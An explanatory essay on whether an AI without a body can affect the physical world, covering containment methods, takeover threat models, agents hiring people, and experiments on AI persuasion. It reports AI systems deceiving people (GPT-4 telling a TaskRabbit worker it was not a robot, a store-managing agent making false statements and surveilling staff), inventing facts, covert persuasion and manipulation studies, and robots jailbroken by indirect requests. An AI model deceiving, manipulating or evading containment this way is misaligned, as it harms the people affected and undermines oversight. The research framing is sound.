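# Why limiting an AI's body does not necessarily limit its influence, and what restricting its internet access can do

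## What is meant by an AI's body, its internet access and its influence?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems are software that runs on computers in data centers and processes and produces text, images or sound. Some steer cars or robot arms, but the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have no moving parts of their own. People have argued for at least fifteen years over how much the lack of a body limits what an AI can do. Some hold that a program without a body can do little harm, and that people can ignore it or, if necessary, unplug it. The usual reply is that a program with an internet connection hardly needs a body, because it can send messages, spend money and operate machines that other people have put online. If so, limiting an AI's influence requires restricting its connection, which AI developers do, though not always successfully.

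### The argument that harm needs hands

In *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, an essay for Discover magazine, Munkittrick (2011) described being skeptical whenever people spoke of an advanced AI *doing* something. In response to a warning that AIs could remove the atmosphere, Munkittrick asked how they would do it. The essay argues that an AI that started on a closed computer network would stay trapped there, and that even one that spread to every other computer would have no access to the physical world without people to do its work. Munkittrick thought it preposterous that such a system would con the scientists who built it, and added that a few dupes could not hand over an economy in which nearly every process still needs human workers. The essay concludes, "I can't see how AGI gets hands," where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that can do most kinds of mental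 work at least as well as people.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee developed the same idea more fully in May 2023, in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. Lee finds it plausible that AI systems will match or pass people at mental work and speed up their own development by writing better AI, but he doubts that intelligence turns into power by itself. The physicist Leo Szilard saw in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible, but building one took six years, billions of dollars and tens of thousands of workers, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use it. An AI with a design for a new weapon would be in a similar position. It would need helpers who kept a secret for months or years, and Lee expects it to have trouble winning them over because it has no friends and can't meet anyone in person. It would also need people to keep it running, since large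 staffs constantly repair the power lines, cables and servers it depends on. Lee estimated that robots able to replace those workers were decades away.

In its strongest form, the argument is that large physical effects take a lot of physical work, and people do nearly all of that work. An AI without a body could therefore cause such effects only as long as people cooperated, and they can stop. The first premise is hard to fault, but the argument does not show that such an AI is harmless. Lee is arguing against the idea of a sudden takeover of the world. He accepts that AI-based hacking tools could damage a factory or a power plant, though he thinks such attacks would remain a nuisance rather than a threat to human existence.

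A separate claim, often made alongside this one, is that intelligence itself needs a body. Francis Heylighen's *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) argued that intelligence depends on rich sensory and motor contact with the world, and so could not arise in a closed system. On that view, a disembodied AI would never become intelligent enough to worry about. Language models have made the strong version of this claim hard to defend. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin gave up an earlier skepticism and now expects the industry to build fully intelligent minds sooner or later, but still holds that an AI can master the physical world only by interacting with it. That may well be right, but the AI could interact through instruments that belong to other people.

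It is hard to say how many people think AI isn't dangerous because it has no body. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked members of the US public why they rejected a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*). Only two of those who disagreed (0.6%) mentioned that AI isn't physical. Another 8.8% said that AI would stay under human control, including one who didn't see why someone couldn't just shut off the computer. Respondents gave these reasons in their own words, so the counts probably understate how many would agree with each reason if an interviewer suggested it.

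In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 35% agreed. Academics averaged 2.93 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5. AI safety researchers averaged 1.29, but there were only about ten of them. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied.

### What there is to unplug

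A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until the model gives useful output. A large model has billions of them. The file does nothing on its own, so someone has to load it onto servers, which are computers with specialized chips, in a building that supplies power and cooling. An ordinary program on those servers takes in the user's words, does arithmetic with the weights and sends back the resulting text. Many servers can run the same file at once, so the "AI" that millions of people talk to is a large number of copies.

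The instruction to "unplug" an AI is vague because it could mean ending one conversation or stopping every copy of the model. Operators routinely end single conversations. Stopping every copy requires finding every server that has one. That is easy enough while the developer holds the only file of the model's weights, but close to impossible once the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, as some companies do.

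A language model outputs text, and the effects of that text depend on the software around the model. In a plain chatbot, the software shows the text on a screen. An AI agent is a model set up to take a series of actions with software tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request and returns the result as new text, and the model writes its next request, until the task is complete or something stops it. A chatbot and an agent can have exactly the same weights and differ only in their software connections. Each connection is a channel of influence, meaning any route by which an AI's output changes something outside its computer. A person who reads the output is also a channel of influence.

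Engineers can narrow these channels in several ways. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an AI carries out its actions. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes a highly controlled environment where a program has only essential permissions and usually can't access the file system or the network. Many sandboxes do have some connection to the outside. An allowlist names the only outside addresses or services that a system may contact. An air gap is the strictest arrangement, with no network connection to outside systems. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains that data then gets in or out only when somebody carries it, for instance on a USB drive.

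### Machines, networks and people

The usual meaning of "body" is too narrow for this argument. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that the fingers of a superintelligence (an AI far beyond the best human minds) would be any electronic device within reach, from laboratory equipment to nuclear warning systems. If such devices count as part of an AI's body, that body grows and shrinks with the AI's connections.

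It is clearer to ask separately which machines an AI can move, which networks it can reach and which people it can talk to. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry by Bloom and Multicore on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, covers limits on all three. It lists physical isolation, "zero control of any machinery" and restrictions on what passes between the AI and humans as ways to contain a powerful AI.

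An AI system can be limited in one of these ways and not in the others. A factory robot with its software on board moves heavy objects and may have no network connection. A chatbot cannot move objects and may be unable to open web pages, yet it talks to millions of people. The term "internet access" causes a lot of confusion here, because users can reach a chatbot over the internet even if the model cannot use the internet to reach anything else. A developer can cut off the model's own access by blocking its outgoing connections, and users may never notice.

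The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the best-known version of the reply, that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". An AI would need a network connection to outsmart financial markets, one of the paper's examples. But it could manipulate human leaders, another example, without any outgoing connection if they read or heard its output. Lee wants to let the AI stay online but put air gaps around power plants and other safety-critical systems, so that no AI, criminal or foreign government can attack them from the internet.

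### Bostrom's two families of control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted methods of controlling a superintelligence into two families in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and much later writing follows his division. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, summarize it. *Capability control* limits what the AI is able to do, and it has four main forms:

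- Boxing confines the AI physically or restricts the information that passes in and out, by limiting its sensors and its actuators (the parts through which it acts).
- Incentives make the AI depend on a reward that humans control.
- Stunting means running it on inferior hardware or giving it inferior data.
- Tripwires shut it down automatically if it shows signs of becoming too dangerous.

*Motivation selection* means trying to shape the AI's goals. Its developers might write ethical rules into it, teach it to stay within certain bounds, give it a procedure for choosing better moral rules than theirs, or add AI to a system that is already benign, such as a human brain.

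Limits on an AI's access to machines, networks and people are all forms of boxing. An off switch belongs with the tripwires, except that a person has to notice the trouble and press it. Most of what Bostrom called motivation selection is now called alignment, which means making an AI inclined to act as its developers and users intend. Boxing is now called containment, which means limiting what an AI can reach or affect, whatever it is inclined to do. Containment appeals because nobody knows how to check an AI's inclinations reliably, and a blocked connection stays blocked whatever the AI's intentions, for as long as the block holds. However, Bostrom recommended capability control only as a supplement to motivation selection.

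*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* proves that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running them will harm people. This is a narrower result than the title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise, and such a strategy would need that procedure. Suppose the procedure existed. For any program T, one can write a second program that runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The second program harms people exactly when T finishes, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can determine this for every program, so the harm-checking procedure cannot exist.

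A barrier that blocks everything doesn't need a checker, because it involves no prediction. But as Alfonseca and colleagues point out elsewhere in the paper, complete isolation also prevents whatever good the AI could have done.

### One model in three setups

Suppose a greenhouse owner has a broken pump and wants to change the watering times. A timer opens and closes the valves, and the owner can set it through a web page. The owner gives the job to the same model in each of these setups.

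| Setup | What the output changes directly | What it changes only through a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat window | The text on the owner's screen | The owner reads the advice, orders a pump and resets the timer |
| Agent in an offline sandbox | Files in the sandbox: the agent tidies the humidity records, then writes and runs a program that works out new watering times | The owner copies the new times out, enters them on the web page and orders a pump |
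| Agent on the open web, with the owner's passwords and bank card | The order, the payment and the timer, so that the valves open at a new hour | The supplier's staff pack the pump, a driver brings it and a plumber fits it |

Each familiar argument fits one row of this table much better than the others. *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski published on Idle Words, argues that Stephen Hawking can't get an unwilling cat into its carrier despite his brilliance, and that an AI on a server is similarly limited because it "would have to talk to people to get what it wants". This argument fits the chat window, though many chat products now include web search or other tools, which moves them some way down the table. Munkittrick's argument about a trapped AI fits the offline sandbox, and the Future of Life Institute's argument fits the open web.

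On the open web, a language model can change the hour at which water flows just by writing, without a robot. The right-hand column is still never empty, and to that extent Lee is right that somebody has to fit the pump. In the chat window and the offline sandbox, one person who knows that the advice came from an AI decides whether to act on it. But on the open web, the supplier's staff are filling an order like any other and have no reason to ask who placed it. The AI doesn't have to trick them or win their loyalty, which Munkittrick and Lee both thought would be very difficult. It is less clear how much else an AI could get done this way. Strangers will pack a pump for anyone who pays, but they are more likely to ask questions about an unusual order, and an AI that can arrange a delivery may not be able to arrange a project that takes years of secret work.

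The owner could also choose a middle option and give the agent an allowlist containing only the supplier's website. The agent could then buy the pump, but the valves would stay on their old schedule until the owner changed it.

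## How can an AI without a body affect the physical world?

An AI without a body can affect the physical world when people or machines act on its output, as with the greenhouse owner's pump and timer. Whether this refutes the no-body argument depends on what exactly the argument claims. Written out in full, it has three premises:

1. To do serious harm, an AI has to change things in the physical world.
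2. Only something with a body can change things in the physical world.
3. The AI has no body.

If all three are true, the AI cannot do serious harm.

Premise 1 is open to question, since an AI could do serious harm by emptying people's bank accounts without moving any object, but critics seldom focus on it. Premise 3 is true of language models. Critics deny premise 2, which could mean two things. If it means that some body has to do the moving, it is true, but then it follows only that the AI can't do harm alone. The full conclusion follows only if premise 2 means that the body must belong to whoever causes the change. That is false, because a person who phones a plumber can get a pipe fixed without touching it.

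Lee's version of the argument avoids this mistake because it depends on whether enough people would cooperate for long enough, which the plumber example does not show.

### Remote workers and prisoners

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, respond to the argument that an AI without a body can't affect the physical world on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they write that an AI that can use the internet directly can do anything a remote worker or a hacker could do from a computer. Many people earn a living from employers they never meet, and their wages buy goods and other people's labor in places they never visit. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare an AI on its owner's servers to the crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. An imprisoned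 boss can still talk to people who are free to move around.

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls the lack of a body "the best possible counterargument" to the idea that a huge population of brilliant AIs could take over the world. He replies that such AIs could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the development of new ones. He adds that they might not need a physical presence at all, because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

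Yudkowsky and Soares's analogies to a remote worker and an imprisoned crime boss omit advantages that an AI doesn't start with. A remote worker has a legal identity and a bank account. A crime boss had an organization before going to prison, and its members know what happens to people who disobey. The analogies show that a newcomer can get ordinary jobs done remotely and that confinement doesn't end authority somebody already has. How a newcomer would gain that kind of authority is a harder question, which Lee raises repeatedly.

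### Routes from text to physical change

Some routes run through people, whom an AI can pay, ask or deceive. Others run through machines that are already on a network. For his 2023 article in Understanding AI, Lee asked a cybersecurity expert for the most important recent attacks of this kind. The expert named three:

- In 2010 a computer worm slowed Iran's enrichment of uranium.
- In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians.
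- In 2021 an attack on a company's billing systems shut down a major American fuel pipeline for a few days.

People carried out all three, but entirely through software, as an AI would. Lee found the list reassuring, partly because Ukrainian utility workers restored the power within hours by bypassing the computers. That requires staff who can run the equipment by hand.

An AI can also supply a design that other people build. Most designs need a workshop, materials and skilled labor, but a computer program needs only a machine to run it. *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, a post on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, says his 2023 argument that language models could do little harm because they could only talk to people overlooked their ability to write code. Nearly every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in the developed world runs on software, and Smith expects AI to write all of it fairly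 soon. An AI could then stop the machines by making their software fail, without a robot body or a human accomplice. Smith doesn't consider this the top danger, since people could probably use a different AI to repair the damage.

### What AI systems have got people to do

The best-known early case dates from March 2023, when OpenAI released its model GPT-4. Researchers at a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, had been testing the model on a task that involved one of the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. The model wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and asked for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model came up with a plausible lie, that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. OpenAI reported the exchange in its technical paper on GPT-4. The researchers had set the task and carried out the model's steps on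 the web, so the common retelling, in which an AI hired a human, overstates what the model did on its own.

An AI can affect the physical world without hiring anyone or even having a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a nonexistent Halloween parade.

AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how four AI agents, each with its own computer and internet access, tried to gather 100 people to celebrate a story the agents had written. The project's organizers had let the agents choose their own goal, then hinted that writing a story was a little unambitious. The agents added the party after a suggestion on Twitter. They made slides, a website and a sign-up form, and found a volunteer host by tweeting. Twenty-three people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco on June 18, 2025.

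The agents were not good at it, and they struggled with problems that would have given a remote worker little trouble. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a budget and then a mailing list of 93 people. All four agents spent four days looking for the list, even after people repeatedly told them it had never existed. They got as far as negotiating with only one venue, and they did not have the $7,500 it asked for. On the 20th day the organizers told them to stop looking for a venue and pick a park. The agents were also repeatedly stopped by websites that asked for a phone number, identification or proof of being human before opening an account.

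By the spring of 2026, an AI agent called Luna was managing a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, had signed a three-year lease on the space and handed it to Luna, which was built on models from Anthropic and Google. According to blooloop, Luna had a company credit card, a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras, and it chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. It also advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two people. Fortune (2026) reported that the lead agent at a café Andon Labs runs in the same way also did the hiring when the café needed a barista.

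Luna's independence had limits. Andon Labs gave it a budget of $100,000 and told it to make a profit, and Moneywise reported that the company's staff still approve significant purchases. The two workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that Luna made false statements about the store, monitored its employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Even so, Luna decided what the shop would sell and chose the two people who went to work there each day.

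RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets any AI agent hire people through software. An agent can search for people by skill, place and price, post a task and pay for it. Semafor reported that one agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the company's count of more than 776,000 sign-ups and notes that the hiring agent usually works for a company or developer.

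It is unclear how much of the hiring is done by AI agents. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks that were on the site on February 20 and found that 99 had been posted through channels meant for software. The true share could be lower or higher, because people can also use those channels and an agent using an ordinary web browser looks like a person. The site's labels did not help, since they described 300 of the 303 posters as human, including everyone behind those 99 tasks. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 genuine tasks on May 31, of which 72 were labeled as posted by an agent or bot and 676 by a human. The 72 came from only 20 account names, and nobody had verified the labels. Just under half of the 779 tasks required physical action, and posters had already canceled more than half of the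 779.

Willing workers were plentiful, with 50,953 applications for the 303 tasks in February. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, a WIRED reporter offered his services for $5 an hour and heard from no agents. He then applied for jobs himself. An agent hiring someone to deliver flowers to Anthropic on behalf of a startup sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated, but after two days he had earned nothing. All these figures come from one young website. Two competitors had a single listing between them in May, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, warns against generalizing until researchers have repeated the measurements on other platforms and at other times.

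In nearly all of these cases, people had given the AI its task, or at least invited it to choose one, and had supplied the money or accounts it used. The cases are therefore good evidence that people will do physical work at a program's request, but much weaker evidence about what an AI could get done against its owner's wishes, or if the work were large, secret or obviously harmful.

### Why small jobs may not add up to large ones

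In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book published in Understanding AI, Lee argues that intelligence can't replace experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to learn to design living things within about a week. Yet they also hold that nobody, however clever, can predict the specific results of evolution, and Lee asks why a superintelligence would be exempt. Biology, wars and elections are too complicated to work out in advance, so even the smartest planner has to try things and wait for the results. Amodei partly agrees. He expects powerful AI to work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and to run as millions of copies, but says the physical world's response time may limit it. Many copies could plan many experiments at once, but each experiment would still need equipment and, for now, usually somebody to look after it.

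Large projects also attract attention. In the comments under his 2023 article in Understanding AI, Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers that wanted to build an army. Almost anywhere in the developed world, it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The factory's workers would figure out what they were making, and some would tell the government. Even on a remote island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, and somebody would notice the deliveries.

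A reader pointed out that anyone can earn money in a remote job and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit. Lee's answer is about armies, and the reader's point holds for jobs that need no permit and arouse no suspicion. Marketplaces such as RentAHuman make that distinction less reassuring because, as Mehta and Deshkumar note, workers see only the description of their own task, not its purpose. Lee's factory workers could work out what they were building because they were all in one place. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore recommends that such sites check combinations of harmless-looking tasks, not just individual ones. Even basic checks were missing in February, when Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 tasks.

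Lee's review also argues that other wartime scientists, such as Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing, gained little political power from their work, like Szilard. Their ideas strengthened leaders who already ran governments. A rogue AI would likewise face institutions that already hold the money, land and weapons, and that could ask other AIs for advice. Lee therefore thinks the best AI should be compared with people helped by the second-best AI.

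One reply from Yudkowsky and Soares is that when OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, large numbers of people demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to recruit anyone. This weakens Lee's claim that an AI would have no friends. But asking a company to restore a product is very different from working in secret for months, and experiments are needed to find out how much AI systems can influence what people do.

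Their better reply is that an AI may not have to win control of an organization, because people may give it control. They write that companies might simply put their AIs in charge of fleets of robots. Andon Labs has already done something similar with a shop. Lee mostly accepts this. When another commenter described AIs that gradually take over communications and weapons, he agreed that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. His remedy is not to put it in charge. The remaining disagreement is partly about how much control people will give away, and Lee admits that they may lack the foresight and discipline to hold back.

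The sceptical case is strongest for the largest harms. Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND wrote in Scientific American about a RAND study of how an AI might wipe out humanity. The researchers concluded that it would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems, such as those that launch nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
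- the ability to carry on without people to support it

Lacking a body is the biggest obstacle for the last item. Smith is more worried about AI now than in 2023, but still expects that it will need humans to act for it physically for years. To cut off a city's power, an AI would not have to outlive the people who maintain its servers.

Limiting an AI's body can therefore limit its influence, but does not necessarily do so. Without a body, an AI can't push anyone or repair its own cables, and it has to wait for others to do its physical work. If nobody acts on its output and it controls no machines, it has no physical influence beyond the computers it runs on. But with willing helpers or networked machines, it can cause a good deal of physical change.

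### What limits on robots still achieve

An AI can affect the physical world without robots, but there are still reasons to limit them. One is that a robot can replace a human helper, who could refuse, ask questions or call the police. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) also notes that a robot can injure people directly, by accident or through misuse, while purely virtual AI does physical harm only indirectly. A robot can also carry its cameras and microphones from room to room, unlike a fixed security camera. And if robots replace enough manual workers, employers will depend less on human labor and have less reason to listen to workers. Lee's argument relies on people being able to stop work, which matters less if machines can do the work instead.

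*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which researchers used only text to get various AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things. The robots refused openly malicious commands, but their language models' safeguards failed against less direct requests. Barez argues that safety training made for chatbots does not carry over well to robots. A chatbot can refuse to give anyone a bomb recipe, but a robot that pours boiling water makes the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Barez wants safeguards that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

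Lee's estimate that capable robots were decades away dates from 2023. Barez reports that in 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. The best robot a year earlier had taken more than two and a half hours. Robots are clearly improving fast, but the 2026 robot ran in its own lane along a route mapped in advance, with a support crew behind it, so its time is little evidence of how well robots could repair power lines.

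In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) think that the benefits of robots outweigh the risks in most settings. They worry about robots that combine human-level AI with free movement, dexterous hands and onboard computers. If millions of people owned such robots, an attacker could take control of them with a single software update. Vermeer and colleagues recommend building robots for particular jobs, requiring minimum levels of security and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. They concede that most, if not all, of these restrictions would have an economic cost.

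One practical advantage of limiting a robot's body is that the limit is easier to inspect than a restriction on its internet access. In 2023, one of Lee's readers suggested a rule that only an operator on site, and nobody on the internet, may control a repair robot. Another replied that it is hard for an inspector to tell whether a robot has a wireless connection, but much easier to tell whether it has hands as good as a person's.

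## How strongly can AI systems influence people through conversation?

An AI that controls no machines can change the physical world only if people act on what it writes, and Lee doubts that a program without friends could win many of them over. Researchers have now put tens of thousands of people into conversation with AI systems to see what changes. An AI might have any of four effects on a person:

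- changing an opinion, such as whether the person supports a policy
- changing behavior, such as whether the person signs a petition
- creating attachment, so that the person misses the AI or relies on it emotionally
- getting the person to break a rule, such as an order not to connect a certain computer to the internet

Evidence for one of these kinds of influence is not evidence for the others. Many people approve of charities they never give to, and someone can be very fond of a chatbot but ignore its views on taxes. Containment depends most on whether people follow the rules, but most of the experiments measure opinions.

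### Changing opinions

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person spent about ten minutes arguing in text with either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents, human and AI, received the person's age, gender, politics and other details. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people moved toward its side were 81% higher than when they debated a human who didn't have them. When GPT-4 didn't have the details, the odds were 22% higher than in those same human debates, a difference that could easily have been chance.

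*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported that the difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 with and without personal details was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). The original paper had made a calculation error and concluded that AI persuades by tailoring its arguments to each person.

A much larger experiment also suggests that tailoring matters little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults, covering 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that argued for it. The conversations averaged nine minutes and raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Giving the model personal information added only about 0.4 points.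 Conversation made a larger difference, persuading people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

AI models have outperformed people who are good at persuading. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points, compared with a group that chatted with an AI about something unpolitical. AI models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models also beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9.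 None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies scored higher than the AI average.

The effects faded, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation with an AI can therefore still have a small effect months later.

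### What made the models persuasive, and how accurate they were

The best explanation for the AI's advantage is that it writes more than the debaters, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage disappeared. The debaters had by then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the coaching did not significantly improve their results.

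The 2025 experiments had already suggested that the number of claims affects how persuasive a model is. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective was telling the model to provide facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could.

Extra training also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, then sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small model that anybody can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. By comparison, they estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. A developer that restricts access to its largest models would therefore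 not prevent other people from using persuasive AI.

Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Across the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated would be most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

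The false claims seem to have been a by-product. Telling one model to make things up led it to make more false claims but did not make it more persuasive. Persuasion depended on how many claims there were, and people were bad at noticing which were wrong. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied.

False claims matter more to persuasion when few true facts support a position. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Instructing them to give only accurate information greatly weakened their arguments for conspiracies, presumably because a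 false conspiracy theory has little true evidence in its favor, whereas a tax policy can usually be argued honestly from either side. That is mildly reassuring, but the protection depends on whoever writes the instructions.

### What a shift means for 1,000 people

An average shift in agreement can come from many people moving a little or fewer people moving a lot, so a shift of 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't mean that 13 in every 100 people changed sides. Suppose the average agreement among 1,000 readers rises from 45 to 58. All of them may have moved 13 points, so that a reader who started at 45 crossed the midpoint but one who started at 20 only reached 33 and still disagreed. Or 260 of them may have moved 50 points while the other 740 didn't move.

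Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, treated support for a government payment of $1,500 a month to everyone as a yes-or-no vote in an imaginary referendum. One conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against a person's view shifted the vote 21 percentage points toward the chatbot's side, compared with chatting with it about autumn.

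That number is large, but the researchers had paid people to have the conversation. The experiment was mainly meant to test what happens when nobody arranges one. The researchers gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, the chatbot began secretly arguing against some users' views on basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted the imaginary vote by about 1 point, or 10 people in 1,000, which was well within the margin of error. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, did detect a small effect.

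The secret campaign was weak partly because it seldom reached anyone. Only about 3.4% of conversations mentioned basic income, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned, although Velez and colleagues had picked a subject that comes up easily and added features to encourage such conversations. But users who probably had more of these conversations were no more persuaded, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. A passing remark is also much weaker than a sustained argument. Users rated the chatbot as more biased than the comparison group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could tell its chatbot to push harder, but then more people would notice the bias.

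Most experiments also leave out competing messages. A participant hears one side and answers questions straight away, while a voter hears from the other side, friends and the news for months. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, a LessWrong post, Tadepalli (2026) points out that political campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere can use these models, and argues that there is no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside the laboratory. This is a fair challenge to treating the laboratory results as a forecast. It is weaker evidence that the models have no influence, since a one-point shift would be very hard to detect outside an experiment and could still decide a close election.

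### From opinions to actions

To measure behavior rather than just stated support, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade some participants to sign, while a comparison group talked to an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

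Different methods worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue changed opinions most but was the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. So the AI seems to have had two separate effects, persuading non-supporters and getting supporters to act.

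The two effects showed no correlation across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment or the eight strategies in the second. With so few points to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that an AI that wins arguments can also get people to do things.

An AI system could get people to give money, at least in small amounts. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues let people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The canvassers had to type, which suits a language model, and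 they might have done better face to face.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro hidden goals in conversations about public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India. Some of the 10,101 participants read information cards instead. The model changed both beliefs and behavior, but the results varied by topic and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether it succeeded. Counting these tactics in a model's output is therefore useful to a developer, but it does not measure how much influence the model has.

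### Attachment and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

People can also like an AI without agreeing with it. *The AI's Poker Face*, a 2026 study of 616 people who held spoken conversations with GPT-4o, found that the model flattered or accommodated nearly everyone. This behavior affected how people felt about the conversation but not how much their opinions changed.

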